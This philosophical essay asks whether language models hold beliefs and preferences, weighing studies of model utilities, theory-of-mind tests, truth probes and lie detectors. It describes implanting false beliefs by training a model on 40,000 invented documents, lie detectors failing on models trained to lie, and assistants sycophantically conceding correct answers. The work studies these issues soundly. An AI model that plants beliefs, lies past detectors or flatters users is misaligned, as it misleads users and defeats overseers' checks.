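If we attribute helpfulness to a chatbot, we are predicting how it will behave in new cases, so the attribution fails if the chatbot's behaviour changes too much from one case to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence of stable goals, which is suggestive but inconclusive, comes from games in which a model has to choose a series of moves. Other researchers have asked models directly what they prefer.

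### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the question for the same pair in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. A model that always answered "A" would therefore be recorded as indifferent between the two outcomes in every pair.

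They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For example, if the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

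A function of this kind predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models' choices also contained fewer cycles of the kind that Davidson looked for in people's choices. In the largest models, under 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

The researchers also tested whether models prefer things as means to other things. They described some situations that would probably lead to a good result and others that probably wouldn't. Larger models' preferences between the situations mostly matched the likely results, but the match disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option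 with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is better evidence of a preference than the A-or-B answers alone, because the utilities also predict answers to a different kind of question, though the test covers only what models say they would do.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities also resembled one another, and suspected this was because the models had learned from much of the same text. An interpretivist needn't conclude that the models are only repeating what people have written, since Ruth also learned many of her preferences from other people. The interpretivist would judge by whether the preferences explain what the model goes on to do.

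In the most disturbing result, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve, *a* ln *N* + *b*, for the value of *N* lives in each country. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

### What happens when a model can say "No preference"

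Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked the countries only because it had to choose. When they asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a middle option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

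They conclude that the questions largely produced the preferences, but this doesn't quite follow. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so if GPT-4o had been choosing at random, or always picking the option in the same position, its answers should have averaged out to a tie. The forced answers therefore show some disposition, though perhaps only a weak one that the model never acts on when it can decline to choose. Alternatively, its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, while its other choices still favour some countries. An experimenter could test which is right by asking it to divide medical supplies between two regions and changing only the names of the countries.

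Khan and colleagues also tested how much trivial changes in format affect models' answers to questions about values. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

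In a less direct test, models rated pairs of job application letters that differed in tone, such as one more individualist and one more collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters sometimes changed the ratings a great deal, most of all for letters that differed in how far they looked to the future. Ratings also changed when the researchers told the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager. But ratings for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy stayed similar under most of these changes. Some attributions may therefore survive rewording even if most do not.

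Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers over different ways of asking, which can reveal a consistent tendency among unstable answers. Davidson similarly took the option each person picked most often as their real preference. But an interpretivist also needs to know whether the tendency is strong enough to predict what the system will do when asked in a new way, and averaging doesn't show this.

These experiments can't show how stable the preferences of newer models are. The five models that Khan and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or early 2025. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models of that period were more consistent, which is some reason to expect newer models to be more consistent too. It is a much weaker reason to expect their preferences to stay the same when questions are reworded, because a model could answer each set of questions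 consistently but give conflicting answers across sets.

### Baking a cake at 450 degrees

A test of belief is easier to design if the experimenter knows where the belief came from. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a model 24 false beliefs, mostly one at a time, and then checked whether it acted on them. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, which the company Meta released in 2024. One of the falsehoods was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the right temperature is about 350°F. The researchers compared three methods:

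- **Prompting:** they added a persuasive statement of the falsehood to the instructions that the model receives before a conversation.
- **Direct editing:** they changed parts of the network that affect what it says about the subject.
- **Training on documents:** they trained the network on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other texts that took the falsehood for granted, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

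A model that has only learned to repeat a sentence about cakes should fail on tasks where that sentence isn't the topic. The researchers therefore asked the models for a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery, and a rough estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each response fitted the falsehood or the truth, and the researchers left out unclear responses. Prompted and trained models usually followed the falsehood, except when it was absurd, while models with direct edits mostly didn't follow it.

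The researchers next challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the falsehood, and they had another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the falsehood, but trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, using details from the invented documents.

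The difference makes sense if we ask what has the belief. A prompt affects one conversation, and the network keeps everything it learned about cakes. The prompted model behaved rather like someone who accepts a premise for the sake of argument and drops it when challenged. Training changes the network, so the falsehood can appear in every conversation.

Training worked much less well for falsehoods that conflict with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it called the law false. Neither a belief in the false law nor a belief in the true one predicts both responses. We could say that the model has both beliefs and that the question determines which one it uses, as Davidson allowed for a man who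 keeps two contradictory beliefs apart. But if we have to list which questions bring out which belief, the attribution begins to resemble a list of the model's answers.

More thinking made little difference. The researchers implanted six falsehoods in a second model, Qwen3-32B, and told it to reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). It rarely changed its answer. This could show that the beliefs were firm, or that the model was bad at questioning its first answer. The researchers suspect that its training didn't reward questioning its existing beliefs.

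Slocum and colleagues also compared the models' internal states, which is not behavioural evidence. Their behavioural tests support attributing some false beliefs to the trained models by an interpretivist standard, since the same attribution predicts what the models write in a recipe, in a program and in defence of the claim when it is criticised. The tests cover isolated facts in models from 2024 and 2025, and they don't show that beliefs could be implanted as easily in current models.

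### Maxi's chocolate and John's apples

Researchers have also tested whether models can attribute beliefs to others, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In the classic test, children hear a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one. The experimenter then asks the children where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. In the original experiment, published in 1983, 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine pointed to the blue cupboard.

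If a model says "the blue cupboard", we may credit it with understanding that Maxi has a false belief. That understanding should also help it infer what a person believes or wants from what he does. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. In their story, John stands beside a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket, and each may hold apples, oranges or both. In some questions the model had to use John's beliefs and likes to predict where he would go, and in others it had to infer his beliefs or likes from where he went.

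Bayes' rule connects the two tasks. Suppose the model gives John a 90% chance of going to the basket if he likes only apples, and a 10% chance if he likes only oranges. If the two tastes were equally likely to begin with and he goes to the basket, the model should be 90% confident that he likes apples. A model can pass this test even if its answers about John differ from people's, as long as they are consistent with each other.

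GPT-4o's inferences didn't correlate with those implied by its own predictions. In a second story, about choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. The model's predictions in one story also didn't match its predictions in the other, although the two stories have the same logical structure. That mismatch is weaker evidence than the failure within each story, because waiting another 85 minutes is a greater burden than walking fifty steps, and a sensible observer could make different predictions in the two cases.

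They also used an easier test, which checked only whether the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o inferred would, by its own predictions, lead to what the person actually did. In the film story, they did more than 80% of the time. Muchovej and colleagues give this result little weight because there are only two possible actions, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to each. It still suggests that GPT-4o often produced a possible explanation, even if it didn't judge well how likely it was.

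Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that the word "thinks" can affect whether a model passes. They gave 17 models 192 versions of stories like Maxi's. In half of them, the main character sees the object move and so has a true belief about where it is. Some versions end with "John thinks the wine is in the …" and others with "John goes to get the wine from the …". Models did better with "thinks" when John's belief was false and worse when it was true.

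Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from how people use "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo did, since otherwise she could have said "Alex knows". A model may therefore take "thinks" as a sign that the belief is false, whatever happened in the story. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, so a tester who used only stories like Maxi's would have seen only improvement. The researchers don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind altogether, and they note that the word affects people in a similar way, though much less strongly.

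They tested models that anyone can download, which are often smaller than the leading commercial models. In a different kind of test, GPT-5 had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that the characters ended up with particular beliefs. It outperformed human participants, but its success depended more on the context than theirs did.

### Can a chatbot undertake a commitment?

In Brandom's terms, saying where Maxi will look means recording one of Maxi's commitments. A participant in conversation must also have its own commitments and take responsibility for them.

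Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than theories on which words get meaning by standing for things. The models learn how sentences bear on one another without first matching words to objects. Arai and Tsugawa admit that the theory fits less well with how the models compute, since the computation uses long lists of numbers rather than claims and inferences. Even a perfect fit would show only that inferential roles describe a model's use of words, not that the model is answerable for anything.

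Ryan Simonelli argued in April 2026 that an inferentialist can separate *sapience*, the ability to understand and use concepts, from *sentience*, the conscious awareness that animals have. If understanding "red" means mastering what follows from calling something red, a system might understand the word without experiencing colour. Brandom also requires someone who uses "red" to be able to respond to red things, which a system that receives only text can't do. A defender could reply that such a system relies on people's reports, as a blind person does to learn that a car is red.

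*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* takes the opposite side. According to Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, it argues that language models conform to patterns of good inference without following the norms behind them. Children learn to speak among people who treat their remarks as right or wrong and hold them to what they have said, whereas models learn which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta agrees, and calls the models' outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything.

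This describes a model's first stage of training better than the later stage. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they may mark one down because it is false or doesn't follow, even if its wording is common, and training then makes such answers less likely. Sambrotta replies that the feedback still produces only statistical patterns. But Brandom's argument against regularities applies to any finite record of behaviour, including a child's. He answers it by appealing to how people treat one another, so a critic has to explain why treating a chatbot as answerable doesn't have the same effect.

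### Keeping, repairing and withdrawing a claim

Some of what Brandom expects of a speaker is easy to observe. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, looks at whether a model's claims license some inferences and block others, and whether it adjusts them when someone challenges it. Suppose a chatbot has told Ruth that Saturday's match is off because the pitch is flooded. She could run these tests:

| What a committed speaker does | Test | Result that would count against it |
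|---|---|---|
| Keeps the claim | Much later, ask for a plan for Saturday | The plan includes going to the match |
| Defends it with relevant reasons | Ask how it knows | It gives reasons that don't support the claim |
| Repairs a conflict | Say that the club has just announced a three o'clock start | It accepts the announcement and still says that the match is off |
| Withdraws it fully | After it takes the claim back, ask whether to cancel her lift to the match | It tells her to cancel because there is no match |

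Ruth also needs to challenge claims that are true and well supported, just as Maya's teacher needed to frown at right answers. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that AI assistants often wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned their correct answers. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained had the opposite fault. They defended their claims when challenged, but often failed to correct false ones when given good arguments.

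Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He had the model restate its position in more strongly moral terms, then suppose that research had contradicted one of its premises. The answers stayed coherent, and the model could discuss how it would revise its view. But Muhammad found that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals", and he concludes that such explanations are tools for people who reason, and not yet clearly moves by a participant in reasoning. One answer from one model can't show how often this happens, but it does illustrate a useful difference between describing how one might revise a claim and actually taking it back.

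Passing all these tests wouldn't persuade Sambrotta, who accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when users prompt them. On this view, chatbots lack the status of being bound by what they have said, and no output can establish it. But an observer can check whether people give chatbots this status. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal considered the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

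That case fits the idea of *proxy assertion*, in which a chatbot speaks for someone else, the principal, who is responsible for what it says. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* rejects this as a general account because most chatbot conversations have no clear principal. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, gives a reason why the lack of a principal matters. A model can refer to the right thing and still say something false about it, or say different things on different occasions, so its users need to know who answers for its claims.

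Scorekeepers also need to know which claims belong to the same speaker. If Ruth persuades a chatbot on Monday that the match is on, and the provider keeps no record of the conversation, it may tell her on Tuesday that the match is off. A scorekeeper who treats each conversation as a separate speaker can't object, because a different speaker made Monday's claim. If she treats the network as the speaker, it has contradicted itself, but she can't make Monday's correction last without help from the company that can retrain it.

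## Is behaviour enough, or do a system's inner workings matter?

Ruth can test a chatbot's claim by asking about it again in a different way, but she only gets more text. In the early 1980s, two philosophers each described a system that would pass every such test. One argued that his system would still lack intelligence, and the other that his would still lack beliefs.

### A list of every conversation

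In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written and stored every sensible conversation of that length. When Ruth types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When she replies, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and continues in the same way. It can tell her that a match is off because of the weather, and withdraw the claim if she gives it a good reason. Block thought the machine no more intelligent than a toaster, and held that any intelligence it seemed to have was its programmers'. His subject was intelligence, but the machine is equally a problem for a behavioural theory of belief, because it looks up what to say about the match without using any information about the weather.

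In his 1983 book *Sense and Content*, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain. Its senses send signals to a computer on Mars, which sends instructions back to the body's muscles. The computer holds a vast but finite list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to any stimulation. The body behaves just as a person would, but Peacocke denied that it had any beliefs or desires.

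Interpretivists can reply that nobody could build such machines. If Ruth has a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, ten turns allow 10³⁰ conversations. Twenty-seven turns allow 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any actual system that passes a long and varied test must therefore be working out its answers. This is a good reason to trust such tests, but it treats behaviour as a sign of the right kind of processing, which a representationalist can accept. An interpretivist may refuse to say anything about impossible machines, but Block asked what intelligence consists in, and that question doesn't depend on whether such a machine can be built.

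Another reply attributes the beliefs to whoever is in control. We don't attribute beliefs to a telephone, because the person at the other end has them. If an operator on Mars moved the body in Peacocke's example, the beliefs could be the operator's, though their contents might change. When the body takes an umbrella, the operator presumably believes that it is raining on that street but wants only to make the body pass for someone who likes to stay dry. An interpreter who gives this reply has to know what is moving the body, and can't learn that by watching it. The reply also works less well for Peacocke's own version, in which the controller is another stored list. The beliefs would then have to belong to whoever wrote the list, and if the list came about by chance, nobody would have them.

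Interpretivists can also add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour. A modest condition would exclude only systems that store their replies one by one. In 2007 Stuart Shieber similarly argued that a conversational test can establish intelligence if we can assume a limit on how much the machine stores. Dennett could accept the modest condition fairly easily, because he already requires a real pattern to have a description shorter than a list of the data, and the condition would require the mechanism to be more compact than the list too. But two systems with exactly the same dispositions could then differ in what they believe, so behaviour would no longer be the only standard.

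### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues for superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface and not on deep architecture. On Schwitzgebel's version, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These dispositions hold only when nothing interferes. Someone who wants to put off a suitor, for example, might wear plaid dungarees despite finding them hideous.

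Schwitzgebel counts Dennett and Davidson as superficialists too. Their theories imply that something made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted exactly as a believer does, though he assumes this is physically impossible. His own "surface" includes conscious experience as well as behaviour, but excludes brain states and low-level processing.

Schwitzgebel first appeals to our intuitions. He imagines an alien that recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and feels what we would feel, but whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible. He thinks most of us would say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous. We would not say this of a creature built just like us that had none of these dispositions.

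His other argument is about the purpose of the word "belief". Suppose it applied only to Trina, who is built in the usual way, and we used "schmelief" for Jordan, who has the same dispositions but a different architecture. We would soon want a third word for what they share, and it would be more useful than the other two because we could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing how they work. Schwitzgebel concludes that this is what we meant by "belief", or should have meant. The argument is persuasive for cases involving friends and birthday presents. But someone who has seen only a little of a system's behaviour may still want to know how it works, as evidence of what it would do next. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because he denies only that the belief consists in the architecture.

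Schwitzgebel's account could exclude Block's machine without referring to its list. If the machine feels no surprise and has no inner speech, it is at best an in-between case of a believer. But its replies can't show whether it feels surprise. To find out, an observer would probably start by looking at how the machine works, so its architecture would matter again as evidence of experience.

For robots and language models, Schwitzgebel proposes a weaker notion, *belief\**, which leaves out experience. Like quasi-belief, it lets people predict a machine without deciding whether it really believes anything. A model believes\* something if it reliably gives the same answer, uses that answer on related questions, rarely contradicts it and keeps to it unless it gets new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.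 It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought that models of that time probably had beliefs\* about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, but lacked them about many other things.

### How a probe works

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think researchers should look inside language models because the models' behaviour is hard to use as evidence. If Ruth chooses a bet that pays a dollar when it rains over one that pays a dollar when it doesn't, she shows that she thinks rain is more likely. We can offer a language model the same choice, but it can't collect the money and may not want it. We can, however, inspect every number it computes.

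As a model processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps, called layers. These numbers are its *activations*. A *probe* is a much smaller program that receives some of the activations but not the sentence. Researchers train it on activations from sentences labelled true or false, then check whether it can classify new sentences from their activations.

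The simplest kind multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), where *z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Suppose there are only two activations, 1.5 and 1, with weights 2 and −1. Then *z* is 2, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.88 that the sentence is true. A real model may have thousands of activations for each word at each layer. The weights define a *truth direction*, and the further a sentence's activations lie along it, the higher this probability.

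A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what it finds a belief:

- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" comes out true, "Paris is not in France" comes out false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
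- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works for cities, numbers and everything else.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to decide what to write.

An imagined experiment illustrates what it means for a model to use an internal state. A model reads that it is raining and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state to make its recommendation.

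All four conditions are matters of degree, and they don't all have the same purpose. Uniformity is partly for the researchers' convenience, since they would have little use for beliefs that had to be read with a new method for every sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track truth piecemeal and still, in a sense, have beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with the principle of charity. Someone training a probe starts with settled facts and assumes that the model knows them, much as Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right about the weather. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, as Lewis's version of charity does, but decided that truth is much easier to test.

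### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences as true or false with over 80% accuracy. The sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes fail to generalise. When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

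Adding negations to the training set is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Nearly every sentence that researchers can safely label true is also easy to check online and accepted by most scientists. A probe could be detecting either of these properties instead of truth and get the same score. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels by searching for an internal state that gives a sentence and its negation opposite values. But the property "most Westerners believe this" roughly meets that condition too, and this method also proved fragile.

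Later work did better. Marks and Tegmark concluded in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations, and supported this by showing that altering activations changed the output. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler's *Truth is Universal* (2024) found two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Their classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

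*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows how much such results depend on which layer is probed. Its main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers. From the fourth layer on, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on others of the same form. In layers 4 to 10, it labelled almost all true negated sentences false and almost all false ones true. It may have been detecting whether the city and the country match, which makes a positive sentence true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Bürger and his co-authors had studied layer 12, where, on this analysis, the model is still partway between the early pattern, in which probes fail on negated sentences, and the later one, in which they work on both kinds.

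The direction also changed with the task. Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so chance is 0.5. A probe trained on sentences that count how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on sentences about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city sentences scored 0.82, so the information was present in a different form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also rotated the direction by almost 90 degrees. These results count against uniformity, at least for simple probes and the small models tested. The researchers didn't compare the probes with what the models wrote, so the results don't show whether the models used the information the probes found.

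A harder test is whether a detector can recognise a system that believes the opposite of what it writes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. For detectors that used activations or word probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still scored 0.82. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

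### A log of a system's thoughts

Even a perfect truth probe would not reveal most of what an interpreter wants to know, such as what the system is trying to do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the larger task of explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a program that takes a full description of an AI system and lists its beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change, which he calls *thought logging*. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen will probably win, a goal of moving the queen, and then the move. A complete log would be endless, since anyone who believes that it is raining also believes that it is raining or snowing, so the program would have to select the important entries.

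Chalmers stresses that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to identify the proposition it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war.

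He presents this as a version of Lewis's problem about Karl. Nobody knows all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can inspect an AI system's structure and activations.

Existing methods supply only parts of a log. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called" to complete, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, which suggests that the edit changed something narrower than a belief. Sparse auto-encoders can find millions of features in a model without anyone choosing them in advance. One such feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. This feature is closer to a concept than to a belief, and other bridges sometimes activate it. Probes can find propositions,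 but researchers can train a probe only if they know which propositions are true. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

A thought-logging program would also need a theory of what makes a state mean one thing rather than another. One common idea that Chalmers describes is that a state represents what it carries information about. Another, which fits Stalnaker's definition of desire, is that a state represents what it leads the system to act on. Chalmers thinks some principle linking belief, desire and action is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. If so, anyone writing the program would have to assume a little of the rationality that Dennett and Davidson assume.

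### Believing that it will rain, or planning as if it will

Ruth is organising a picnic for 200 people. She thinks rain is unlikely, but a washout would be a disaster, so she books a hall and plans the day around rain. At even odds, she would still bet on dry weather. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls her attitude *acceptance*. She treats "it will rain" as settled for the purpose of planning the picnic, without believing it.

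Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Something that Ruth merely accepts can guide what she does and fit with the rest of her plans, and she can accept claims on any subject. A state in a language model could therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and be either. Friedman and Duede hold that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. An experimenter should therefore vary the context:

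| Change | If Ruth believes that it will rain | If she only accepts it for the picnic |
|---|---|---|
| The picnic shrinks to two friends | She still expects rain | She stops planning for rain |
| Someone asks what she'll wear for a walk that day | A raincoat | Ordinary clothes |
| A much better forecast arrives, and a washout would still be a disaster | She stops expecting rain | She may still keep the hall |

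The stakes affect what people do even when they accept nothing. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. On a scale of how bad things are for her, carrying an umbrella rates 1, and getting wet rates 3 on an ordinary day and 20 before an interview. Without the umbrella, the expected badness is 0.6 on the ordinary day and 4 before the interview, so she takes it only to the interview, though her belief about rain is the same on both days. To find out what she believes, the experimenter needs a choice in which getting wet doesn't matter, such as Ivan's bet, and must also know that she wants to win the bet.

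Friedman and Duede are right that the context has to vary, but the evidence may not have to come from behaviour, since researchers could also read a model's activations in each context. Friedman and Duede grant that someone might design data for a probe that does this, but call it a research task in itself. The results of Poulis and colleagues show one difficulty. When the probe's reading changes with the wording of a request, the model may have changed its attitude, or it may only have encoded the same attitude differently.

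Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues as an example of the research they favour. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers can report these shifts without claiming that models have beliefs. The result can therefore help someone decide how far to trust a model after a long conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model had changed its beliefs or only what it accepted in that conversation.

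### When looking inside breaks a tie

A system's inner workings can sometimes show whether it is working out its answers or looking them up. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2. The network memorised the examples early in training, then later switched to a general method, in effect placing the numbers on a circle and adding the angles. The possible sums are finite, so a complete table would give the same answers as this method. Researchers can tell whether the network is using a table or the method by tracing the calculation, without first deciding what the network believes.

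The same kind of evidence could refute one of the strange accounts of Ruth, on which she wants nothing and has a stored response for every situation. If we take this as a claim about her brain, it implies that she is a version of Block's machine, which neuroscientists could in principle disprove.

They would find it harder to rule out the account on which she wants to get wet but always acts against her desires. Suppose they found a quantity in her brain that is high for outcomes in which she stays dry, and a mechanism that picks the action with the highest value. We would naturally call the quantity desire, but someone could call it aversion and say that the mechanism picks whatever she is most averse to. The wiring is the same under both descriptions. The first is better only if we assume that desires tend to bring about what is desired, which is already a rule of interpretation.

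The board game Othello gives a more encouraging example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes on its activations, they could predict whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing, with an error rate of 1.7%. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from the moves itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to change a disc on the represented board, and the model then chose moves that suited the altered board.

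Later researchers found that simple probes worked much better when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. But it is also a case where inner evidence favours one of two descriptions that fit the same moves. Such evidence doesn't rule out every rival description, since a state that responds to rabbits also responds to undetached rabbit parts, whether it is in a brain or a computer.

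Researchers testing a lie detector need another way to know what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents to implant false beliefs, then judged from the models' answers whether they had succeeded. Cooney verified hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to other tasks. This method favoured beliefs that appeared in the reasoning, and Cooney admits that this partly explains why the detector with access to the reasoning did best. If a probe's result later conflicted with a model's written reasoning, the researchers could not assume that the probe was right just because it measured activations. They would have to look at what else the model did and ask which belief made better sense of it.
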